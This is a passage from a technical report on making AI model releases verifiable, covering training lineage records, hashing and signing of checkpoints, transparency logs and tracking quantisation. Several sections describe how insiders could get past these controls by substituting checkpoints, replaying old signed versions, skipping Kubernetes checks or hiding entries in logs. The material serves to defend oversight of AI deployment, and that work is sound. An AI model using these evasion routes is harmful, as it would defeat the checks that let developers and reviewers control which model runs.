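Even a record of the final weights does not identify the product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. It used the same arrangement for the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) describes that pair's safeguards as a layer of configuration applied when the model runs.

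Manifests for the two products would have the same weight hashes but different classifier lines, so their identifiers would differ. This difference affects which test results apply to both products. Testing the weights without safeguards gives a rough upper limit on the harmful help either product can provide, as long as neither adds tools or prompts that make the model more capable. But a test showing that Fable 5.1's classifiers block an attack doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would block it with those classifiers relaxed. System prompts can also affect results. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the prompt on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Customers who use the API without those instructions may not get the same improvement.

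Government evaluators deliberately test configurations that the public can't use. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says developers let it switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous behaviour so that it can measure a model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI says the institute disabled them for the same reason when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

A result obtained this way is evidence of how the model behaves without those filters. It does not show how often a member of the public could get the same behaviour from the service. The evaluation record should therefore cite a manifest that lists the filter classifiers as switched off, and the developer needs to test the release separately with its filters on.

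### Connecting the tested checkpoint to the final one

A developer can connect an early test to a later release by recording the lineage between them. For each stage of training the record gives

$$R_i = \big(h(c_{i-1}),\; t_i,\; h(c_i)\big)$$

where $c_{i-1}$ is the checkpoint at the start, $t_i$ describes the data, code and settings used, and $c_i$ is the checkpoint at the end. An auditor checks that the hash at the end of each stage matches the one at the start of the next, from the tested checkpoint to the final one. A gap means that the developer can't account for some of the changes.

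A helpful-only model may be on a side branch and not an ancestor of the release. In that case, the lineage has to trace both models back to their last shared checkpoint. Even an unbroken record doesn't prove that the training took place as described. An insider could write a false $t_i$ between two genuine hashes, and only someone able to rerun that stage or inspect trustworthy logs of it could detect the false entry.

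Lineage shows what the developer did to the model after the test, but engineers can't reliably predict from it how the model's behaviour changed, so they have to repeat some tests on the final checkpoint. The best tests to repeat are those on which the early checkpoint came close to a danger threshold, and those that measure anything the later training was meant to change.

Repeating an evaluation takes less work than running the first one if the evaluators can reuse their setup. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in its main test should in theory take about a day, although breakdowns often force restarts. The evaluators would still need to check that the setup suits the new checkpoint, or they might mistake the effects of an unsuitable setup for a loss of capability.

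The repeat also has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose the early checkpoint succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts at a task and the final one in 20 per cent. Evaluators who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, need about 200 attempts on each checkpoint. With 20 attempts on each, they would expect two successes from the early checkpoint and four from the final one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

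Such numbers are practical to get from automated tests but not from sessions with human experts. Anthropic divided its work on Mythos 5.1 partly this way. It ran its automated tests for help with novel biological weapons on the final version, while the human experts mostly worked with the earlier snapshot. If the two versions get similar automated scores, the expert findings probably still apply, but a large difference would be a reason to bring the experts back before release.

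## Hashing and signing the approved checkpoint

The developer signs the manifest so that nobody can substitute files and edit the manifest to match without being detected. For the hypothetical Heron 2, the procedure has five steps.

1. A program hashes every file in the release folder.
2. It lists the files' paths and hashes in a fixed order, such as alphabetical.
3. The developer signs the list with a private key.
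4. The developer stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
5. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares each result with the list.

In symbols, if the files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ have paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the list is

$$L = \big((p_1, h(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, h(f_n))\big)$$

and the signature is $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(L)$, where $sk$ is the private key. The recipient uses the matching public key to check $\sigma$, and accepts the received files $f'_i$ only if $h(f'_i) = h(f_i)$ for every $i$ and the folder contains nothing else. The release manifest can go into the folder as one more file, so that the signature also covers the settings it records.

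Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users could then mix signed files. For example, an attacker could pair Heron 2's weights with an older chat template, and every signature would still be valid. A single hash over the whole model prevents mixing but forces the recipient to read the whole model to check one file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, therefore recommends signing one list that contains a separate hash for each file.

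The paper also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. A signature made only at publication would still be valid on a model swapped after the safety review. The developer can avoid this by signing the list when training ends. Reviewers check that signature before testing, and whoever approves the release signs the same list afterwards.

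### Hash trees

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets one short value stand for terabytes of data. A program cuts the model into blocks and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value remains, called the root. With four blocks whose hashes are $L_1$ to $L_4$, the root is

$$r = h\big(h(L_1 \,\|\, L_2) \,\|\, h(L_3 \,\|\, L_4)\big)$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Changing any bit of a block changes that block's hash, then the hash of its pair, and finally the root. With SHA-256, the most common hash function, the root is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the model.

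Someone who has the root can check one block without the rest of the model. To check block 3, they hash it to get $L_3$, join it with $L_4$, hash the pair, join the result with $h(L_1 \,\|\, L_2)$, and hash again. The final hash should equal $r$. The two extra values can come from an untrusted source, because a false value would produce the wrong root. A model with $n$ blocks needs about $\log_2 n$ extra values. A one-terabyte model cut into one-megabyte blocks has a million blocks, so checking one takes 20 extra values, or 640 bytes.

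Practical designs add a marker to each input before hashing it, to distinguish blocks of the model from pairs of hashes. Without it, an attacker could pass off two joined hashes as a block.

Trees also help an auditor find where two copies differ. If the roots don't match, the auditor compares the hashes one level down and follows whichever branch differs. Finding one damaged block in a million takes about 20 steps. If almost every block differs, the cause is probably a different or converted model, not a disk fault.

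A plain list of hashes is enough for checking a whole model on arrival. A one-terabyte model split into one-gigabyte pieces needs only 1,000 hashes, which take up 32 kilobytes. A hash tree becomes worthwhile when the blocks are small, for example if a machine checks every block it reads from disk.

### What hashing costs

Hashing a model requires reading every byte of it. At 2 GB per second, one reader takes 500 seconds to read one terabyte. Sixteen readers in parallel take about 31 seconds if the storage can deliver 32 GB per second and the processors can hash the data as fast as it arrives.

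With SHA-256, several processors can't share the work of hashing a single file, because each step uses the result of the previous one. To hash a large file in parallel, a program has to cut it into pieces and list a hash for each piece. BLAKE3, a newer hash function, uses a tree internally, so processors can hash different parts of the same file at once.

A server has to read the weights to load them, so hashing them as it does so may add little delay. Delays matter more during training. If a run saved a one-terabyte checkpoint after every hour of training and waited for the hash, hashing with a single reader would lengthen the run by about 14 per cent, while using sixteen readers would lengthen it by about 1 per cent. Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* explains that the company's open-source signing library left checkpoint signing off by default because of such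 delays. Google still preferred to sign every checkpoint in long jobs on shared machines, because an attacker could otherwise wait for an interruption and make training resume from a corrupted checkpoint.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a public standard for this procedure. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, hosts the project, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead it. They released version 1.0 of the software on 4 April 2025, after about a year's work (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, specifies the signature format so that other programs can produce and check the same signatures.

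An OMS signature is a single file, `model.sig` by default, with three layers. The innermost layer is a statement that pairs each file's path with its hash, written in the in-toto format, a standard way of recording claims about files. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer, called a Sigstore bundle after the free signing service Sigstore, adds what the recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The signature is stored separately from the model, so it works with any model format. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that embedding it would have meant adapting a growing number of formats.

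A developer could sign and check Heron 2 with these commands:

```
pip install model-signing
model_signing sign heron-2 --signature model.sig
model_signing verify heron-2 --signature model.sig \
    --identity "$IDENTITY" --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The `sign` command opens a login page, then writes the signature. The recipient has to give the `verify` command the expected signer's identity and the login service that authenticated them. Without this requirement, an attacker could sign a substitute checkpoint with their own account and it would pass the check.

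Red Hat demonstrated the tool on a small IBM model. The check succeeded at first but failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after the configuration file was deleted.

The checking software can also have faults. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in the command-line tool, which could report that verification had passed when it had failed. The tool also returned the code for success, so an automated pipeline relying on that code would have loaded a tampered model. A team can catch faults like this by regularly testing that the checker rejects an altered model.

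### Who signs models

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was released on 10 October 2025. In May 2026 it was still the newest version, and the Python package registry still listed it as alpha software.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication. It instructs users to download the model, signature and certificate from NGC, so an intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download could detect the change.

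Other adoption is more tentative. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its signing product list model signing as a "Technology Preview". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first says that the standard has been integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, but then describes an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, so the signature shows whose account uploaded the model but not who trained it.

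These examples all concern models that companies distribute. Less is publicly known about whether frontier developers sign the checkpoints they keep to themselves. By mid-2024 Google was "in the process" of signing records that tie each model to the account that trained it, with the stated aim of preventing any insider from changing a model's weights undetected. The white paper doesn't show how many models the signing covered or whether Google finished the work.

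In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had begun signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and had already detected one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch" this way. These signatures can reveal changes to text in transit, but they don't identify an approved checkpoint. The published roadmap doesn't mention checkpoint signing, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't do it, because the company withholds parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

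The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity for model signing:

- **Basic artifact integrity.** The developer signs the model as a sealed object, which shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.
- **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also connect the model to the earlier models and other components from which the developer made it.
- **Structured attestations, model provenance, and policy integration.** Signed records describe how the developer built and tested the model, and software uses them to decide what may run.

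The NVIDIA and IBM signatures provide the basic level. A developer that wants its servers to run only reviewed models needs part of the highest level. The reviewers must sign a statement that they approved the model with a particular root hash, and the servers must refuse any model without such a statement. The Coalition's scheme allows for signed claims about test results, but its paper doesn't define tests for whether a company has reached a level, so a company's claim to have reached one would need further evidence.

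### Who controls the key

OMS supports several ways of holding the signing key, and each requires something different of an insider who wants to sign a substitute.

The simplest way to store the signing key is to keep a long-lived private key in an ordinary file. An insider who copies the file can sign a substitute checkpoint at any time, on any computer, and the company may never find out. If the company does find out, it has to give every recipient a new public key and make sure they stop accepting the old one.

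The SolarWinds intruders altered the company's software before the company signed it, so better protection for the signing key would not have stopped them. The Coalition for Secure AI, however, gives the attack as an example of attackers exploiting leaked keys.

A company certificate authority issues certificates that link each signer's public key to a name. Recipients trust the authority, so the company can replace a signer's key without contacting them all. To forge a signature, an insider would need either an authorised signer's private key or enough control over the authority to obtain a certificate in that signer's name. If recipients accept any certificate the authority has issued, an employee who has one for another purpose may be able to sign a model. Recipients should therefore check the name on the certificate and whether the company has cancelled it.

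A hardware security module is a device that stores the signing key and signs with it internally, so the key never leaves the device. An insider can't copy the key, but can still sign a substitute checkpoint if they have the PIN and can send requests to the device. Once the company cuts off their access, they can't sign anything else. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* explains that the OMS tool can read the PIN from a file. This is convenient for automated signing, but it lets anyone who can read the file and reach the device sign.

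With Sigstore, the signer logs in instead of keeping a long-lived private key. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) lists the main steps. The signer's computer creates a temporary pair of keys and obtains a token that confirms the signer's identity from a login service such as Google's. It sends the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with proof that it holds the private key. The authority returns a certificate linking the public key to the signer's identity. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, this certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which the company can check for signatures it did not make.

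An insider would need control of the signer's account, perhaps through a stolen password and second factor or an unlocked laptop. An administrator of the company's login service might be able to issue a token in a colleague's name. Automated jobs can also have identities, and if recipients trust whatever a particular training script signs, anyone who can edit that script can make it sign a different model.

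Google (2023) argued that a tampered model will either fail verification or lead investigators to the attacker. But if the attacker signed it with a stolen account, the signature will lead them to the account's owner instead.

A developer may not want a public log to reveal that it has an unreleased model. OMS lets the developer use a private Sigstore service instead. The employees who run that service may control both the certificates and the log, so the developer would need to assign those duties to different people.

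### Requiring several signers

With any of these arrangements, the developer can require more than one signature. Suppose three people can sign, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance in a given year of turning dishonest or losing control of their key or account. If one signature is enough, the chance that someone could sign a substitute is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9 per cent. If servers require two of the three, it falls to

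$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

with $p = 0.02$. Requiring two signatures instead of all three also lets a release go ahead when one signer is ill.

The calculation holds only if the signers are independent. One intruder could compromise all three signers if they use laptops managed by the same administrator, and one executive could pressure all three if they work for the same manager. A signer at an outside evaluator would reduce both risks. Using different kinds of key, such as a hardware module for one signer and a login for another, would also help.

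Signers also need to check the hash independently before they sign it. If a release engineer emails them a hash and they all sign it, the engineer still decides what they approve. The safety reviewer should instead compare the root hash with the one in the evaluation record, and a second signer should compute it from the stored checkpoint. An insider would then have to alter both the evaluation record and the stored checkpoint to get a different model signed.

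Each signer can produce a separate OMS signature file, and the server can run `verify` once for each required identity. But an insider who can edit the server's list of trusted signers could add their own name or reduce the number of signatures required, so changes to that list should need as many signatures as a release.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a comparable rule for ordinary software. Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* described the company as "implementing two-party controls", which require two people for a sensitive action.

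### What a valid signature leaves open

**A bad model can carry a valid signature**, because neither signatures nor hashes can reveal poisoning during training. When Google says in its OMS 1.0 announcement that users can trust a signed model, it assumes that the training infrastructure wasn't compromised.

**An attacker can replay an old version.** Suppose the developer releases Heron 2, discovers that users can easily get it to help with cyberattacks, and signs a repaired version. An intruder could then put the old files back on the servers with their original signature. The check would succeed because the developer did sign those files. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't prevent this, because its signatures are designed to remain verifiable after the certificate expires. Otherwise, users would have only minutes to check a model.

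The most direct defence is to configure servers to accept only the root hash of the current release. Alternatively, the developer can put a release number in the signed manifest, and each server can store the highest number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. A newly installed server has no stored number, so it also needs a recent signed statement of which release is current. If the statement expires after a day, an intruder can't use last month's statement to make an old release look current.

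Signing a new statement every day keeps a key in constant use, which makes it easier to steal. The developer can sign these statements with a separate key that servers don't accept for approving models. If a new model is faulty, the developer can return to an older one by signing a new manifest that lists the old weights and has a higher release number.

**Some files may be outside the signed list.** By default, the OMS tool leaves out files related to the version-control system Git. The signer can exclude other files, and since version 1.1.0 the signature has recorded those exclusions so that the checker can skip the same files. In that version, Sigstore also added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not on the list. The option is convenient for users who keep notes beside a model, but dangerous if the loading software uses any file it finds in the folder, because an intruder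 could then add an adapter without changing any listed file. Production servers should leave the option off, and the approver should read the list of exclusions before signing.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes Sigstore's tool for checking models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers. The tool lets a program start only if the signature on the model it uses passes verification. But the program reads the model from storage after the check has finished, so anyone who can write to that storage could replace the files in between. The tool is also at an early stage of development, and it checks only programs that carry a particular label when they are created, so an insider could avoid the check by leaving the label off.

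Making the storage read-only before the check largely prevents an insider from swapping the file between the check and loading, as long as the insider can't reverse the setting. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying the model just before it is loaded from disk into memory. Better still, the server can copy each piece of the model into memory, hash that copy and use the same copy to answer requests. Replacing the file on disk after that would not change the model in use, so an intruder would have to alter the server's memory instead.

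## Publishing model releases in a tamper-evident log

A signature shows who approved a model, but not how many other models they approved. Suppose someone who controls the signing key for the hypothetical Heron 2 signs a second set of weights and gives it to a single customer. That customer's check succeeds, and nobody else has reason to look for a second set. A dishonest developer could similarly give evaluators one signed manifest and run the service from another. Requiring several signers makes this harder, but if the signers cooperate, outsiders still have no record that would reveal the extra signature.

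A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but can't alter without detection. If customers refuse any release that isn't in the log, anyone who signs a second model as Heron 2 has to publish an entry for it, which the developer's staff and the reviewers can see. Web browsers have relied on such logs since 2015.

### How web certificates came to be logged

A website proves its identity with a certificate, which links the site's name to its public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any site.

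In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. On 28 August someone used one of them to intercept the connections of users in Iran, as Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency*. DigiNotar had known about the breach for more than a month by then, and it went bankrupt in September. Investigators found at least 531 false certificates but may never know the full number, because DigiNotar's own records were incomplete.

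Laurie and his colleagues at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record bad certificates along with good ones, so that a site's owner can see every certificate issued for the site. Browsers enforce logging by refusing unlogged certificates. Google's Chrome began requiring logging in January 2015, at first only for certificates that involve extra identity checks.

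That September, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. An authority owned by Symantec had issued it during an internal test (Eijdenberg, 2015). According to the digital-rights group EFF, this was the first wrongly issued certificate discovered through the logs. Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After the DigiNotar breach, by contrast, outsiders had no independent record to compare with the company's own.

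### How the log works

The log is a hash tree like the one a developer can build over a model's files, except that its leaves are entries and it keeps growing. Here is a log with eight entries, $e_1$ to $e_8$:

```
                     root
               /              \
           P                      Q
        /     \                /     \
      A         B            C         D
     / \       / \          / \       / \
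   L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
   |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
   e1   e2   e3   e4      e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Each $L$ is the hash of one entry, and each value above the $L$s is the hash of the two values directly below it. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. The result, a *signed tree head*, commits the operator to the full contents of the log at that moment.

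An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To check $e_6$, a customer needs three hashes: $L_5$, $D$ and $P$. The customer hashes $e_6$ to get $L_6$, combines it with $L_5$ to get $C$, combines that with $D$ to get $Q$, and combines that with $P$. The result should equal the signed root. As with the blocks of a model, a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and one for a billion entries needs 30.

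An operator could still show a customer an entry today and delete it tomorrow. A *consistency proof* exposes this by showing that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a customer saved the tree head when the log had six entries. The proof that the eight-entry log extends it consists of $P$, $C$ and $D$, and the customer checks that

$$r_6 = h(P \,\|\, C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_8 = h\big(P \,\|\, h(C \,\|\, D)\big)$$

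where $r_6$ and $r_8$ are the two signed roots. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries, $P$ or $C$ would have changed and no set of hashes could satisfy both equations. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, put the maximum length of a consistency proof at $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes for a log of $n$ entries, or 672 bytes for a million.

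These proofs show that an entry is present and stays there, but not that the developer intended it. *Monitors* regularly download all the new entries and look for ones they did not expect. A monitor for Heron 2 would raise an alarm at any entry in the developer's name that the release team couldn't explain.

An operator could evade the monitors by keeping two trees. It would show the customer receiving the second Heron 2 a tree that includes it, and show everyone else a tree without it. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can deceive readers this way, and that their protocol alone does not prevent it.

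One remedy is for readers to compare tree heads. If two heads from the same log can't both be correct, the operator's signatures on them prove the deception. Another is to appoint *witnesses*, independent parties who each remember the last tree head they saw. A witness signs a new head only after checking a consistency proof from the old one, and readers ignore heads without enough witness signatures. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would put such signatures into web certificates.

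The number of signatures that readers require determines how many witnesses an operator must corrupt to make them accept conflicting heads. If there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $t$ signatures, at least $2t - n$ witnesses must sign both heads, which an honest witness never does. With three witnesses and two required signatures, the operator must corrupt one witness. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator must corrupt three, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

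Certificate authorities weren't willing to wait for an inclusion proof, which could take hours or days during an outage. Instead, the log immediately gives them a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. A log operator working with an attacker could use that interval to hide an entry. AI developers can avoid this problem by waiting for the proof, which adds little to the days or weeks a safety review already takes. They could also log a release a day before serving it, to give monitors time to object.

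### What is running and what is still a proposal

Rekor, the public log in which Sigstore records signatures, already accepts models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposed using Rekor so that people who download a model can be sure they see the same version as everyone else. The signing tool stores Rekor's inclusion proof in the signature file.

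Logging a model takes little time compared with hashing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues took about 32 minutes to hash the 2.3 terabytes of files for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and about 0.6 seconds more to sign and log the result. Checking the signature and proof added about six milliseconds to the time a user spent hashing. But a Rekor entry shows only that someone signed a model, not that the model passed a review.

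The checksum database for the programming language Go is a better precedent for enforcement because Go's standard download tool checks new packages against it by default. The database holds a hash for each public version of a Go package. *Right to History* (2026) lists Go's system among those that adopted Certificate Transparency's tree structure.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a general design for logging signed statements about products, and a developer could use it to log statements about a model. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) set it out in June as a proposed internet standard.

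1. The developer signs a statement about the model. If the contents are sensitive, the statement can contain only their hash.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its published admission rules.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.
4. A customer checks the receipt without having to contact the operator.

The operator also has to log its admission rules, so it can't relax them without anyone noticing. In May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues preferred Sigstore partly because SCITT's developers described their work as unsuitable for production. The published standard makes SCITT easier to adopt, but someone still has to run a log for AI releases and persuade developers to use it.

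Designs specific to AI are mostly research proposals or drafts. *Atlas* (2025) is a research framework that would log datasets, models and each transformation between them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. It was an individual draft, due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed. It doesn't include a public log of releases, so a provider could keep two complete chains and show each to different people.

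*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) addresses models that keep changing after release. At each step, the provider hashes the current weights together with the previous hash, so altering any past state changes the latest hash. However, checking one old state requires the full weights from every later step, whereas a hash tree would require only a few hashes. The design also relies on a single outside validator, so nobody else could detect collusion between that validator and the provider.

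A developer could also publish hashes on a blockchain, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes for openly available models. Laurie rejected Bitcoin-based systems for web certificates because of their energy use and because users would have to trust whoever establishes the agreed version of the chain. A log with a few witnesses offers similar protection against rewriting while using far fewer resources.

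### An entry for a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still log the release. An entry for Heron 2 might look like this:

```
developer:          Heron Lab
product:            heron-2-general
manifest:           commitment 83d1
evaluation report:  commitment 5c7e
approved by:        safety reviewer, outside evaluator
approved on:        3 September 2026
replaces:           entry 4
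signatures:         one from each approver
```

A *commitment* fixes a value without revealing it. The developer picks a random 32-byte number $s$ and publishes

$$c = h(s \,\|\, m)$$

where $m$ is the hash of the release manifest. To open the commitment, the developer gives an auditor $s$ and $m$, and the auditor recomputes $c$. The developer can't pretend that $c$ stood for a different manifest, since that would mean finding two inputs with the same hash.

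Publishing $m$ itself would not reveal the weights, but anyone who had seen $m$ in a leaked test record could recognise the release, and a repeated value would show that the developer had gone back to an old version. The developer uses a new random number for each entry, so two entries for the same manifest look unrelated.

The evaluation report needs its own random number, so that the developer can open one commitment without opening the other. If the developer publishes the report with that number, readers can check that they have the version the approvers saw and that the developer hasn't changed a test result since.

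Each approver signs the whole entry so that nobody can move the approval to a different manifest. The log's admission rules should reject an entry that lacks either signature. The approvers could still write a false date, but the first tree head that includes the entry shows the latest time it could have been written. If the developer starts serving Heron 2 before that time, the release wasn't logged in advance.

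An intruder can replay an old inclusion proof as easily as an old signature. The developer therefore withdraws Heron 2 by adding an entry that refers to the original, and servers must look up the product's newest entry before they load anything.

The developer may eventually be able to make the whole system public. *Safety cases we can check together* suggests placing an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a release schedule fixed in advance. The copy might become public once openly available models exceed it on every risk that evaluators track. Anyone could then check the old hash and the recorded tests against it. That check would come too late to protect the model's users, but a developer that expects it has a reason not to log a false manifest.

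### Objections to the design

A developer could log the reviewed Heron 2 and serve another model without breaking any of the log's rules. The log contains what the developer approved, and users of a hosted model never receive files to compare with the entry.

Someone has to check that the model on the running machine matches the log entry. An auditor with access to the servers could hash the loaded files and compare them with the opened commitment, but this covers only the machines the auditor checks, at the times of the checks. Hardware attestation could cover more. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that assess grant applications. The processor signs a statement of which model, prompt and scoring rules it loaded, along with a hash of the answer. The agency logs the statement, and an applicant can compare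 it with an approved manifest without seeing the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute already combines attestation with a public log.

**Someone has to watch the log.** Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina CA issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company learned of them from outside reports. According to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates*, a security researcher publicly reported three of them on 3 September 2025. Cloudflare has no evidence that anyone exploited the certificates, but an attacker would have had about eighteen months to do so.

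A log of AI releases would be far smaller than the certificate logs, which cover billions of certificates, so one person could read every entry. Recognising a bad entry would be harder, because the commitments that protect the developer's secrets also prevent outsiders from telling an authorised manifest from a substitute. The developer's security team could tell them apart, as long as the people who make releases don't control the monitoring. The outside evaluator could check that each entry that names it cites a report it wrote. Members of the public could look for products on sale that have no entry.

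**Frequent entries reveal commercial information.** Birkholz and colleagues note that even a log containing only hashes can reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. A rival that saw ten Heron entries in two weeks might guess that a launch was near or that something had gone wrong.

The developer could hide the pace of its releases by publishing one entry a day, whether or not anything had changed. Each entry would contain the root of a small private tree with, say, 64 leaves, most of them random filler. A proof for one release would need six more hashes, or 192 bytes. But a rogue insider could hide an unauthorised release among the filler, so the developer's monitors would have to account for all 64 leaves every day. The extra secrecy is probably worth the extra work only for developers that change their models often.

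**Developers may leave some models out.** Birkholz and colleagues accept that companies can refuse to log their statements or log only some of them. They propose that customers reject anything without a receipt. Customers would have to insist on this, because few developers volunteer. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has a signing option, but research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that publishers had used it for fewer than 2 per cent of the models there.

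If a developer uses a model only internally, there is no outside customer to refuse it for being unlogged. A legal duty might not cover such a model either. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose in *AI Model Registries* that governments require developers to report qualifying models before public deployment, which would leave out models that are never deployed publicly.

A developer could instead configure its internal servers to load only logged models, and keep that log private. Outside witnesses can check the log's consistency from hashes alone, so they could prevent the company from rewriting it and still not learn what the company was building. An auditor could read the entries later under a confidentiality agreement. The log would still miss any model that an employee ran on a machine without the restriction, so the auditor would also need a list of the company's machines and a way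 to check that the list was complete.

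## Carrying the approval through conversion and deployment

A developer can hash, sign and log an approved checkpoint and still find that no file on its production machines has the same hash. Engineers usually change the files between approval and use:

- **They split the model.** A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. As *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) explains, that is too much for one processor with 80 GB of memory, so engineers cut the model into pieces.
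- **They reorder the numbers** so that the processor can read them faster.
- **They merge adapters.** Adding an adapter to the original weights once saves the software from computing it separately for every request.
- **They quantise the weights.** At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 35 GB and fits on one processor.
- **They compile the model** into a program for a particular kind of processor.

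Splitting and reordering leave every number unchanged, so an auditor who knows the layout can reassemble the pieces and check them against the original hash. Merging is harder to undo because the software rounds the sums. Quantisation can't be undone because it discards information.

### How rounding changes the weights

A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. The software therefore divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a step size $s$ for each block. It stores each weight $w$ as a whole number $q$ and later computes with $\hat{w}$, where

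$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q$$

Here are four weights rounded with a step of 0.03:

| Approved weight | Stored code | Value used in service |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1873 | 6 | 0.18 |
| −0.0421 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 0.0938 | 3 | 0.09 |
| −0.2310 | −8 | −0.24 |

Every value has changed, the second by more than a quarter. The result also depends on the step. With a step of 0.031, the last code would be −7 instead of −8, and all four values used in service would be different again. Many conversion tools search for the step that gives the smallest error, so a tiny difference in their arithmetic can produce a different file.

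### Recording each conversion

The developer can connect the served files to the approved checkpoint by recording every conversion. Google treats quantisation as building a new product, which needs its own record of origin. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron 2 makes a cheaper 4-bit version. The conversion system would sign a record like this:

```
output:        4-bit weights 6e02
input:         16-bit weights 9f2c, 41d7
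calibration:   file 77ac
settings:      recipe 0b5d
tool:          converter image 91ce
run by:        conversion service, version 5
finished:      4 September 2026
```

The developer runs the model on sample text to gather statistics on which weights matter most, and stores them in the calibration file. An auditor checks that the input hashes match the approved files and that the output hash matches the served files. Records of several conversions link together the same way as the lineage of training stages.

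Developers can use an existing format for these records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification that grew out of Google's internal controls and is now at version 1.2. A SLSA provenance record lists the hashes of the inputs and outputs, the settings, and the identity of the system that did the work. It uses the in-toto format, as does the model-signing standard. *Sentry* (2025) describes in-toto as a framework in which each party logs which steps it performed and how. *Atlas* explains that a company can also use in-toto to specify who may carry out each step and in what order, then check the signed records against those rules.

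Someone who controls the conversion system could quantise a substitute model and record the approved model's hash as the input. According to Google, a high level of SLSA assurance therefore requires the software that writes the record to run in an environment the person requesting the job doesn't control.

Even an accurate record shows only how someone made the file. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating such records as proof of human authority or of a system's safety. The approvers still have to sign a new release manifest for the 4-bit version, because its weights have a new hash.

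### Repeating the conversion

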